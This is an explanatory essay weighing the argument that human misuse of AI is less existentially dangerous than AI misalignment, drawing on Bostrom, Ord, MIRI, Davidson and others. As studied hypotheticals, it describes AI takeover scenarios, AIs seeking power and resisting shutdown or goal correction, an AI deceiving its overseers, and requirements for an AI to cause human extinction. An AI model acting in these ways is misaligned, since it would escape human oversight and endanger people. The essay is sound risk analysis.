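# The self-interest argument that AI misuse is less existentially dangerous than misalignment

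## What misuse, misalignment and existential catastrophe mean

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) commonly separate the harm that people do with an AI from the harm that an AI does in pursuit of goals nobody meant it to have. According to the self-interest argument, misuse is the lesser existential danger because people who misuse AI have selfish reasons to keep humanity alive and a misaligned AI does not. "Misuse", "misaligned" and "existential" are technical terms here, and authors use them slightly differently.

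### Who wanted the harm

People usually classify AI disasters by who wanted the bad outcome. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes three categories. In misuse, the people involved wanted the outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but an error caused it. Grace then questions this scheme, because both some people and an AI can want the same disaster.

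Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), safety researchers at Google DeepMind, draw nearly the same distinctions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In their example of misalignment, an AI confidently gives its overseers an answer it knows is wrong, and the answer passes their checks. In their example of an accident, which they call a mistake, an AI running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes rare, so they concentrate on misuse and misalignment. Hadshar (2023) notes in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit had a similar focus, on misuse and loss of control.

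Shah and colleagues count something as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company trying to stop its customers from misusing its product, but it excludes a developer who uses an AI to harm everyone else. The self-interest argument needs a wider definition because it concerns a would-be ruler who may well own the AI. Misuse in this wider sense is harm that people cause by deliberately using an AI that does what they ask.

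An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand and does not imply that it has feelings. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this kind of wanting with the chess program Stockfish, which steers every game towards a win and changes its tactics whenever an opponent gets in the way.

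Modern AI systems can acquire unintended goals because developers train them instead of writing their goals in by hand. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives two examples. Researchers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's top, but it learned to stand the red block on end. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful. Thorstad adds that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned, but this is little cause for concern. The existential worry is about an AI that gives human life and freedom so little weight that some other goal easily outweighs them.

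### Which disasters are existential

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Toby Ord: an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His book *The Precipice* (2020) lists extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the book, also titled *The Precipice*, Ord explained potential as the range of futures still open to humanity, some of them extraordinarily good. An existential catastrophe permanently closes off almost all of that value. A high death toll alone does not make an event an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and perhaps a tenth of the world's, but Ord does not count it because civilization did not collapse.

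For AI, four outcomes need separate names.

| Outcome | Who is left | Existential? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with survivors who can recover | Enough people to rebuild | No |
| Extinction | Nobody | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment by AI | Perhaps many people, with no control over their future | Usually |
| Permanent rule by a few humans | The rulers and their subjects | Yes, if life under them is bad enough |

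The first outcome can be very bad. Ord guesses that humanity would survive even a full-scale nuclear war, though he calls the question unclear. If the survivors lived at subsistence level forever and never rebuilt an advanced civilization, the war would still be an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023) includes this case among the examples in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of rival definitions that uses early extinction as the benchmark for judging whether other events would be about as bad.

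Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the claim that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that escape human control and impose this loss of power, and does not assume that humans ought to hold power forever. The table includes the word "usually" because, as Greaves argues, if AI replaced humanity and filled the future with flourishing beings of some other kind, the loss of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Ord's definition also allows for this, since Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out that Ord's "humanity" includes any new moral agents that humans give rise to. The exception would not cover an AI that turned the planet into paperclips and left no such successors.

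Permanent rule by a few humans is a form of lock-in, a state of the world that nobody can undo. Strict permanence is a demanding requirement, and Greaves tests it with an imaginary global dictatorship that has about a 1 percent chance of falling. Suppose a free future is worth 100, the dictatorship is worth nothing, and freedom was certain before the coup. The best possible future is still worth 100, so there is no loss under a definition based only on the best case. But the expected value, which weights each future by its probability, has dropped from 100 to 1. Greaves concludes that the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, and that "potential" is best understood as expected value.

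How these outcomes rank depends partly on ethics. Some philosophers doubt that early extinction would be so bad, for instance because they think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. Greaves expects that even they would count a lasting technological tyranny as a catastrophe. Some hold that suffering on an astronomical scale would be worse than extinction, and the risk of it is called a suffering risk.

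### An AI that does as its operator wishes

AI researchers often call a system "aligned" if it tries to do what its designers or users want, whatever that is. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses the word in this narrow technical sense. "Obedient AI" is a plainer name for a system that reliably does what its operator wants.

Suppose one operator has an obedient AI far more capable than any human organisation, and nobody else has a comparable system. The operator asks it for control of the country. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention that the AI might take control covertly or manipulate the population into welcoming the operator as their leader. Either way, the AI has served its operator perfectly and without malfunctioning, at the expense of everyone whose wishes it was not told to consider. Giving more people such systems would not remove the danger, since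 each of them could then attempt the same thing.

The plan works only because the AI obeys. An operator cannot count on an AI to build a dictatorship if it follows orders only when they suit its own goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore see a tension between reducing the two dangers, because many techniques that make AI follow human wishes plausibly also make it more useful to a tyrant. They think the tension is avoidable in principle. For example, an AI with a robust final goal of protecting people from harm would have reason to refuse to help a would-be dictator, but it would not be obedient in the sense above. Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests, one of the defences that Shah and colleagues describe. This works against outsiders, but whoever controls the training can leave the refusals out.

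### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal that it pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily be wise or find some goals too silly to pursue. It could devote its skill to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

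Bostrom argues that a mind this capable might still fail to discover what is morally right and act on it. He says that even if moral facts exist and fully rational beings cannot help acting on them, a system could be very good at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts.

This thesis is about what is possible. It supports talk of "arbitrary goals" to the extent that capability alone doesn't ensure that an AI cares about people, but it doesn't predict which goals training will produce. Thorstad thinks the stock examples exaggerate. In one of them, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In response to this sort of evidence, MIRI's essay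 argues that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. The exchange shows that a model trained on human writing can recognise what is wrong with the tumour plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do with real power.

### Why a harmless goal can lead to a search for power

Bostrom's other example of an odd final goal is calculating the digits of pi. Imagine an AI that cares about nothing else and plans far better than people do. More computers would let it calculate faster, so it has reason to acquire them, along with the electricity to run them and the materials to build more. Being switched off would end the calculation, so it has reason to prevent that too, even if it has no fear of death. It also has reason to stop its makers from correcting its goal, because with a new goal it would calculate fewer digits.

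Humans affect the AI's calculation because they might switch it off, and because they are made of, and live on, matter and energy that it could use. Bostrom concludes that such an AI might cooperate with humanity for as long as cooperation yields the most digits, and turn on humanity as soon as it expects destroying it to yield more. The AI would act without malice, and MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a building site.

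Most of these steps still hold if pi is replaced with another goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals all give an agent reason to seek power, resources and its own survival. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom describes an AI whose only task is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, becoming slightly more certain each time, provided its goals gave it no reason to limit its use of resources.

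Critics accept much of this but dispute how much follows from it. Thorstad points out that an agent may not pursue something that is useful to it, let alone pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the argument that AI will resist shutdown even if resisting causes an existential catastrophe. One could fill the gap by assuming that the AI places no final value on human welfare, or that its other goals can outweigh the catastrophe. The pi calculator places no final value on human welfare only because the example stipulates it.

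Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that for an AI far superior to humans, taking control could bring large benefits with few drawbacks, especially if its goals have no natural stopping point. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's goals by giving it a random utility function, which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each possible final outcome, with every reshuffling of the scores equally likely. Power is useful to most such agents. In many situations, however, we can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals, so the thesis often predicts little. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, such as an AI in a position to take over the world.

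### AI takeover and human takeover

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses obedient AI to seize that power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw a closely matching distinction between an "AGI takeover catastrophe" and an "AGI misuse catastrophe", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive ability. The AI could be equally capable in both cases, which differ in whose goals then determine what happens to everyone else.

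A takeover of either kind might not kill anyone, and it might not last. An AI could take control and leave billions of people alive but powerless. A junta with an obedient AI could kill millions and still fall within a decade, which would be a catastrophe that survivors could recover from. People can also misuse AI without taking over anything. A terrorist who gets an AI's help with a biological weapon may not want to rule, or even to survive.

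## How researchers and strategists have stated the argument

Nobody has written a standard paper on the self-interest argument. Its proponents have mostly stated it in passing, in blog posts, forum comments, interviews and one popular book, usually in reply to someone who feared that the wrong person would end up with powerful AI. They make several different claims, and one can accept any of them and reject the rest. Some argue that the people who could have ended civilization have never wanted to. Some compare what people want with what an AI might want. Some say that human weapons leave survivors and an AI might not. Others say that nobody will control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, so it hardly matters who builds it.

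### Dr. Evil and the founding of OpenAI

When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, they described a non-profit that would give its work away. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few, especially if each served as an extension of some individual's will. Altman wanted to avoid "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether giving the technology to everyone would also empower Dr. Evil, and Musk said the founders had debated this. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He feared a single dominant AI that either went "off the rails" or came under Dr. Evil's control, and he saw having many AIs as the remedy for both misalignment and misuse.

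The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and thought both sides had missed the main danger. They talked about who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. If Dr. Evil managed to use one, Alexander wrote, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because a usable degree of control by anybody was more than humanity had any right to expect.

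Alexander suggested replacing Dr. Evil with two other characters, in the spirit of Bostrom's work. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test a design for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral may not wish anyone harm, but he wants to finish first and skips the tests, so he wins any fair race with an AI that has no concern for humans. If the research is published, he can win even more easily by downloading Dr. Good's unfinished design and switching it on. Alexander compared OpenAI's plan to an imaginary 1920s scheme in which well-meaning elites try to prevent atomic despotism by mailing every household instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb that destroys a hemisphere if assembled slightly wrong.

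Alexander then considered the futures that OpenAI's founders might be trying to prevent. One company might dominate AI, or rich people might get better AI than everyone else. At the extreme, Google might secretly build an AI more powerful than the US government and take over the world. He said he would prefer constitutional government to that, but asked whether Google's co-founder Larry Page, with superintelligent help and an end to scarcity, would be a worse ruler than those the world already had. He thought none of these outcomes was comparable to the likely destruction of the human race. As a precedent, he noted that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for a few years and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly failed to press its advantage.

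Alexander's post claims that almost nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, and that a bad controller would be better than none. His support for the second claim is thin. His examples, Larry Page and the United States of the 1940s, are milder than Dr. Evil, and a reader who pictures a sadist in charge may not be glad that someone is in control. The argument depends more on the first claim, which Alexander acknowledged would fail if AIs could quickly outgrow the US military "while still remaining well-behaved". In that case, he wrote, people would have to worry about Dr. Evil and should not give him the research.

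He doubted that it would be easy to make an AI behave well. Excellent engineers have spent years on Google Maps, and it still occasionally directs a driver over a cliff. Google patches such errors, but a system smarter than its makers might refuse the patch, even if it recognized the error.

Fear that AI would fall into the wrong hands has also motivated people to build it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) look back with "ambivalence or regret" on their institute's part in this. MIRI introduced DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to their first major funder, and Altman once called Yudkowsky critical to the decision to start OpenAI. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a sardonic account of how the warnings backfired, in which people heard that superintelligence was extremely dangerous, concluded that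 it must also be important and valuable, and decided to build it before somebody else could monopolise or misuse it. If that account is even partly right, the belief that misuse is the greater danger helped start the AI race, which people worried about misalignment now want to stop.

### Power without the will

One version of the argument has no well-known author and appears mostly in online discussion. It holds that destroying civilization takes both the power and the will. Nuclear and biological weapons have given perhaps a hundred actors the power for decades, but none has had the will. An advanced AI could have both, because it would be extremely powerful and, if the instrumental convergence thesis is right, would have its own reasons to seek control.

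A misaligned AI could wipe out humanity without wanting to. People have driven many species to extinction this way, because they wanted something else from the same land or water. Those who make this argument compare humanity to such a species. They think the history of humans threatening other humans is the wrong guide to this risk, because people who use weapons also have to live in the world afterwards.

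An obvious objection is that AI could give far more than a hundred people the power to destroy civilization, and sooner or later one of them will want to use it. The usual reply is that most people do not want to destroy civilization, and the most capable systems will at first belong to a few organisations. Before one of the rare exceptions gets an AI strong enough to use as a tool for ending civilization, somebody else will probably be running a stronger one that could end it unaided. This does not require a sudden leap in AI progress, only that the step from dangerous tool to dangerous agent takes less than several decades. If progress were slower, other dangers would have time to arrive. For instance, an amateur might use an AI to modify viruses at home without understanding how to contain them.

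The historical record is weaker evidence than it first appears. The actors with the power to destroy humanity have mostly been governments, and in most of them no single official could launch an all-out attack alone. Procedures may therefore deserve some of the credit for the world's survival, and an individual with an obedient AI could act without them. The record also shows only that people lacked a motive to destroy humanity, whereas the self-interest argument depends on their having a reason to preserve it. The record is not reassuring at all about permanent tyranny, because plenty of people have wanted to rule everyone they could reach but lacked the power to establish one.

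### What people want from other people

In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might help someone seize power, said that he leaned towards preferring an AI takeover to a human one. A commenter disagreed: "Almost no competent humans have human extinction as a goal." The commenter argued that a takeover by an AI would show that its values were not the intended ones. Its goals would be unpredictable, and many of the possibilities would kill everyone, whether or not the AI wanted that for its own sake. The commenter added that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, has often produced goals quite different from those the trainers had in mind.

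Some people have wanted everyone dead, but the claim is about "competent" people. It assumes that someone able to take over the world, or to build or steal the AI needed to do so, is very unlikely to want this.

The argument so far is only that human rulers would lack a reason to kill everyone. Another participant objected that no human has ever had so much power, so nobody knows what such a person would do. The commenter replied with a reason for rulers to keep people alive, which is that beyond their physical needs, people mostly want things from other people. They may want unconditional love or to have everyone "cowering in fear", but neither is possible in an empty world. The commenter had no specific study to cite and was only guessing that AI imitations would not satisfy the desire. The guess is important because a ruler who was satisfied with imitations would not need real people for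 this purpose.

Others in the same discussion also argued for preferring a human ruler to a misaligned AI. One wrote that most people have "values that require other people to at least exist", and that power-seekers can have terrible wishes about what happens around them but rarely care much about distant galaxies. This participant thought a human takeover would probably bring misery close to the dictator and a fairly good universe beyond the reach of quick communication. Another compared Stalin with Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. Stalin had to sleep, wanted validation and love, had a single body that others could harm, and would die one day, perhaps leaving heirs with better intentions. Sceptics replied that a dictator served by powerful AI might escape nearly all of these limits, including death.

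Davidson gave a statistical version of the comparison, then questioned it. We know roughly how human values vary. Most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, even if some also want awful things. We know far less about the values of future AIs, so the range of possibilities is wider. As an illustration, suppose people's values average 0 on some moral scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs' values average 1, which is better, with a standard deviation of 3. If both distributions are bell-shaped and only agents scoring below −1 seize power, the humans who seize power average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8. The AIs that take over are therefore worse on average than the people who do, even though the average AI is better than the average person.

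To Davidson, whether an agent seizes power seemed to depend more on whether it respects the law and cooperates with others than on how good its long-term aims are. On this view, an AI takeover would be strong evidence that training had failed to make the AI obedient, but only moderate evidence that the AI wanted something terrible. Davidson granted that an AI with very alien values might do nothing of value with the future, and that this was less likely with a human.

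The commenter who compared goals also argued that tyranny is preferable to extinction, because things might one day improve even under a murderous dictator who left some people alive, while extinction would permanently remove that chance. This is a sound reason to prefer a dictatorship that might fall, but it is much weaker if the dictatorship is locked in and has closed off nearly every chance of change.

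### Who would be left

In late November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin argued that even the worst cases of climate change, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave parts of civilization standing, and the people there could rebuild, while a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave nobody alive. Ord's guess that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war is consistent with Buterin's claim that such a war would leave survivors.

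An AI that had taken over could notice a remote community of survivors and act against it, whereas a nuclear arsenal, once used, can't search for the people it missed or adapt when they hide. MIRI gives two reasons why the AI might kill them, besides its possible use for the matter and energy that people live on. The survivors could build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a real rival. Even if the AI saw no threat in them, it might build self-replicating machinery so fast that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months, even for people in hiding.

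Buterin's version has the advantage of not depending on human kindness or self-interest. A terrorist who sincerely wanted to kill everyone with a virus would probably still fail, because some people live in isolation and others would survive infection. But this compares a superintelligence with more familiar weapons. If a person ordered an obedient superintelligence to kill everyone, it could hunt down the survivors just as thoroughly as a misaligned one could. At that level of technology, only the wishes of the person in control would keep people alive, so the argument would again depend on the claims about human goals.

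Buterin's version also covers only extinction. A dictator who wants subjects will deliberately leave survivors, so their existence is weak evidence that humanity has kept its potential.

### Nobody holds the weapon

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) takes this passage as their central thesis. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, one of their online answers to common objections, they reply that it makes no difference whether good or bad people get there first: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They argue that AI developers understand their systems less well than the operators at Chernobyl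 understood their reactor. The operators had a well-understood device and careful manuals, which they neglected, but nobody has written such a manual for AI.

MIRI's essay explains why a developer's intentions would make so little difference. Developers have to choose the right goal for an AI (outer alignment) and then get that goal, or any particular goal, into the system (inner alignment). Stories about wishes that go wrong are about the choice of goal. MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near having that problem, because they cannot yet give an AI any particular goal. Training rewards behaviour, and the system picks up whatever internal drives happened to produce it. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success and in the process gave them a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to junk food.

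If MIRI is right, it makes no difference whether a saint uses these methods to train a superintelligence to care about human flourishing or a tyrant uses them to train one to enforce his rule forever. Either would get an AI with strange goals that neither of them chose, and would die along with everyone else. MIRI writes that the builder does not have an artificial superintelligence (ASI); instead, "the ASI has you." The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar point in an endorsement on the publisher's page for the book, calling the competition to build smarter-than-human machines "a suicide race" rather than an arms race.

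Other versions of the argument ask what a person would do with an obedient superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone will have one under present conditions. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on human motives, and it would hold even if the tyrant were the cruellest person who ever lived or wanted humanity extinct. Bostrom distinguishes the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. Yudkowsky and Soares think a world that hasn't solved the control problem will never face the political one.

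People who make this argument can still think the political problem would be serious. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if someone did have a superintelligence as far above humans as humans are above ants, it would probably give them a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. A would-be dictator hopes for that kind of advantage, and his colleagues' position gives no reason to think such a person would be merciful.

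The argument also does not apply to weaker AI. In a passage quoted in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is asked whether the United States should build superintelligence before China does. He agrees that the country with more advanced AI will have the more advanced military, and says it stops mattering "who builds them" only once the AI is an uncontrolled superintelligence. Before then, there may be a period when AI is strong enough to win a war and obedient enough to follow a general's orders. The claim that nobody could control a superintelligence does not rule out a human takeover during that period.

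How much weight the argument deserves depends on how hard alignment is, one of three questions that Kraus thinks the book leaves open. Kraus doubts the comparison with evolution, because no engineer was watching evolution, pausing it, running tests and making changes. AI systems might also help with the research needed to align their successors. If that work succeeds, someone will control the AI after all, and it will matter a great deal who. Kraus also questions whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and asks how the world will have prepared before the first superhuman system appears. These doubts bear more on the risk of extinction than on the claim about control, since an AI that tried to take over and failed would not have been under anyone's control either.

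MIRI's leaders are far more confident. In their essay, they put the chance of human extinction at upwards of 90 percent unless governments step in soon. They also reject the idea that the "right" people should build superintelligence before the "wrong" ones do, so they call for a worldwide halt.

### Opinion in 2025

*Book Review* endorses the 2025 book's thesis with one amendment, adding "probably" before "dies". The reviewer says people tell stories about evil companies, chief executives and presidents because an AI with bizarre goals makes a poor character, and that such people are "also problems, but not the central problem". The reviewer also expects AI short of superintelligence to cause plenty of trouble, but thinks humanity can probably muddle through.

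Commenters on Davidson's post were more divided. One said that the question had often come up at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with suffering risks, and that various people had concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. Another expected the two kinds of takeover to have similar ranges of outcomes. This commenter had a low opinion of the average person's values and thought extinction would be better than some of the things people might do to each other.

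Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, takes both misuse and misalignment seriously. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that he once thought the best protection against a power grab was for good people to reach AGI first. He now expects events to be so chaotic that "even good guys will be tempted to abuse their power". He favours a compromise on openness. The public should know what the latest systems can do and be able to watch the people making decisions about them, and outside scientists should be able to study the systems. But terrorists should not be able to get the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he reports that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated those companies and could take whatever it really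 wanted. A careful developer might therefore reach AGI first and still have it stolen.

In the same interview Kokotajlo imagines a world in which a handful of companies each run perhaps a million copies of their best few models, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. Much like Yudkowsky and Soares, he says that nobody currently chooses the values of those minds, because alignment remains unsolved. But he also says that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". A ruler with enough obedient AI would no longer need other people to grow food, collect taxes and fight, as rulers always have, but might still want an audience.

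## The premises the argument needs and what follows from them

A dictator's wish for an audience would support only part of the self-interest argument. The rest depends on what a misaligned AI would do, and on how much it matters that some people survive. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. What misusers want requires living people.
2. Nobody who is capable of killing everyone is an exception.
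3. Misusers control the AI, and the effects of what they do with it, well enough to get what they want.
4. A misaligned AI's goals give it no reason to keep people alive.
5. A misaligned AI would be able to get rid of them.
6. Outcomes with survivors are much less bad than extinction.

Premises 1 to 3, about misusers, imply that misuse will leave survivors, while premises 4 and 5, about misaligned AI, imply that an AI takeover may well leave none. Premise 6 is a moral claim, and without it a difference in the number of deaths is not necessarily a difference in existential danger. Most proponents state one or two of the six premises and assume the rest.

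### Surviving, ruling and making money

People who misuse AI might want to survive, to rule or to make a profit. All three are selfish reasons to avoid human extinction, but they would lead misusers to spare very different numbers of people.

Someone who only wants to survive has a reason to keep themselves alive, along with anyone they depend on, such as farmers, doctors and engineers. If machines did the work of those other people, self-interest would still be a reason not to release a virus that would kill the person releasing it, but not a reason to hold back one for which that person had the only vaccine.

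People who want to live also take risks. Carlsmith notes that many have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory, an ideology or even a scientific discovery, and thinks this especially likely when the risk looks small and the prize large. Suppose that ten leaders each accept a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, themselves included, in order to get ahead of the others. If the risks are independent, the chance of extinction is about 18 percent, although all ten leaders want to survive. (The figures are only an illustration.)

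Someone who wants to rule needs subjects, but far fewer than eight billion. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A ruler who kept 8,000 subjects and killed everyone else would therefore avoid extinction but kill 99.9999 percent of humanity. Wanting to rule gives a dictator a reason to avoid extinction, but it also gives them a reason to make the dictatorship permanent, which makes lock-in more likely.

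The profit motive protects the most people. A company that sells to the public loses its income if the public dies, and it also needs suppliers, courts and a working currency. But this reason to keep people alive covers only those with money to spend or work to sell. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that as AI replaces human labour, people can lose influence over the economy and the state, including the influence they have through voting and consumer choice. If a firm's machines traded mainly with other firms' machines, the firm would have few human customers to lose.

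Profit also gives people little reason to protect those who are not yet born. Grace thinks one likely route to a bad outcome is an AI that gives a group of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources, which they neither own nor care about. If the loss were large and permanent enough, it could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody wanted anyone to die.

If misusers did not need living people to achieve their aims, self-interest would give them no reason to keep humanity alive. Misuse might still leave survivors, because killing everyone is difficult and most people do not want to do it.

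### Exceptions and mistakes

None of these motives restrains a person who wants to die and take everyone else along. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describing most individual bad actors as "disturbed individuals" whose behaviour is almost by definition "unpredictable and irrational". He thinks the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI that makes mass killing easier.

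A few exceptions don't refute a claim about typical misusers, but they do matter for a claim about total risk. If 1,000 people could each use AI to kill everyone, and 999 of them never would, then people with this power would hardly ever want extinction, but the remaining person could still cause it.

The premise therefore becomes harder to defend as more people gain access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it plausible, "if not overwhelmingly likely", that some of an AI's many users will have nefarious purposes. Most such purposes fall far short of extinction. The premise holds only if the few people who want extinction never get an AI capable of causing it. This is easier to believe when three companies have such a system than when anyone can download it.

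Even misusers who want humanity to survive might not get their way, because the AI might not obey them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore reject the premise that misusers would control the AI.

If a would-be dictator's AI turns on him and kills everyone, people will probably classify the disaster as misalignment, since he did not want it, even though his ambition helped cause it. This classification makes misuse look safer than it is, because the more careless misusers are about controlling their AI, the more of the deaths they cause will count as misalignment rather than misuse.

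Control can also fail partway through a plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish an AI that shares its operator's present goals (static alignment) from one that adapts when those goals change (dynamic alignment). A ruler who orders the destruction of a rival country and then changes their mind needs a dynamically aligned AI, because a statically aligned one might continue with the attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that long, complicated plans for misuse would be harder to carry out with only static alignment, but that even a partly aligned AI might do catastrophic damage in a single act.

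Even if the AI obeys perfectly, the weapon might spread further than its user intended. Work by Vermeer and two colleagues gives some support to the view that such a mistake is unlikely to end humanity. They studied how an AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and concluded that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To get close to 100 percent, someone would probably have to design a combination of pathogens, spread them quickly around the world and find a way to kill the communities that isolated themselves. A mistake with weapons of this sort would more probably be a catastrophe with survivors. Nobody has done a comparable study of weapons that a superintelligence might invent, and if those were hard to control, their users' good sense would not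 make misuse much less deadly.

### What a misaligned AI would do with people

Having no reason to keep something is different from having a reason to destroy it. A hiker has no reason to preserve a particular pebble and will usually leave it where it is. The argument therefore needs more than its fourth premise. Either people must be in the AI's way, as the instrumental convergence thesis suggests, or the AI's projects must be so large that they kill people as a side effect. The premise is also stronger than it has to be in one respect, because an AI could have a slight reason to keep people alive and still kill them for a stronger reason. Which reason is stronger depends on what the AI wants and how much keeping people alive would hinder it.

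Carlsmith raises the possibility that developers train away an AI's tendency to harm people directly but not its tendency to seek power. Such an AI could take control of the world and leave its inhabitants alive, which might be an existential catastrophe but would not be extinction.

Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to remove humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support once society began to collapse. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but thought that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

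The requirement that an AI adopt extinction as an objective is open to dispute. In MIRI's scenario of runaway machinery, waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable whether or not the AI aims to kill people. Vermeer's team studied three familiar threats, and its list of requirements may not apply to technology not yet invented.

The need to operate without human support is more revealing because it connects the AI's abilities with its motives. An AI that relies on people to run power stations and make computer chips cannot safely kill them, so it has a selfish reason to keep them alive. Once robots can do that work, the AI can kill them safely and loses that reason not to. The same robots would end a human ruler's practical need for workers. The difference between the ruler and the AI would then depend on whether the ruler still wanted people around for their own sake, or for company, admiration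 or obedience.

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, puts the chance that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone at 80 percent if earlier safeguards had failed. The reviewer is unsure whether intelligence would be enough, and writes that John von Neumann, perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world, especially as a disembodied mind attached to a computer. The comparison is weaker for an AI that can run many copies of itself and control factories, and the reviewer accepts that a superintelligence would be a lot smarter than von Neumann.

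If a misaligned AI had good reason to keep people alive, or could not kill them all, misuse would be no less deadly than misalignment, even if misusers were as selfish as the argument assumes.

### Whether it is enough that some people survive

A disaster can be existential without killing many people. The claim that outcomes with survivors are much less bad than extinction is therefore most plausible when the survivors can recover both their numbers and their freedom. It is most doubtful under permanent tyranny, and anyone who shares the preference for AI takeover in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* has reason to question it. If the claim is false, misuse may still kill fewer people than misalignment, but it no longer follows that misuse is less existentially dangerous.

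If life under a dictator leaves room for hope, life under a misaligned AI might too. It would be inconsistent to treat survival as a great consolation after a human takeover but as none after an AI takeover, unless there is reason to expect that the AI's rule would be worse or harder to end.

### Less deadly, less risky and less urgent

People draw three conclusions from the self-interest argument, often without separating them: that misuse is less deadly than misalignment when it happens, that it adds less to the total risk, and that it deserves less work. The premises about misusers and misaligned AI support the first conclusion, but total risk also depends on how often each disaster will happen, which none of the premises address.

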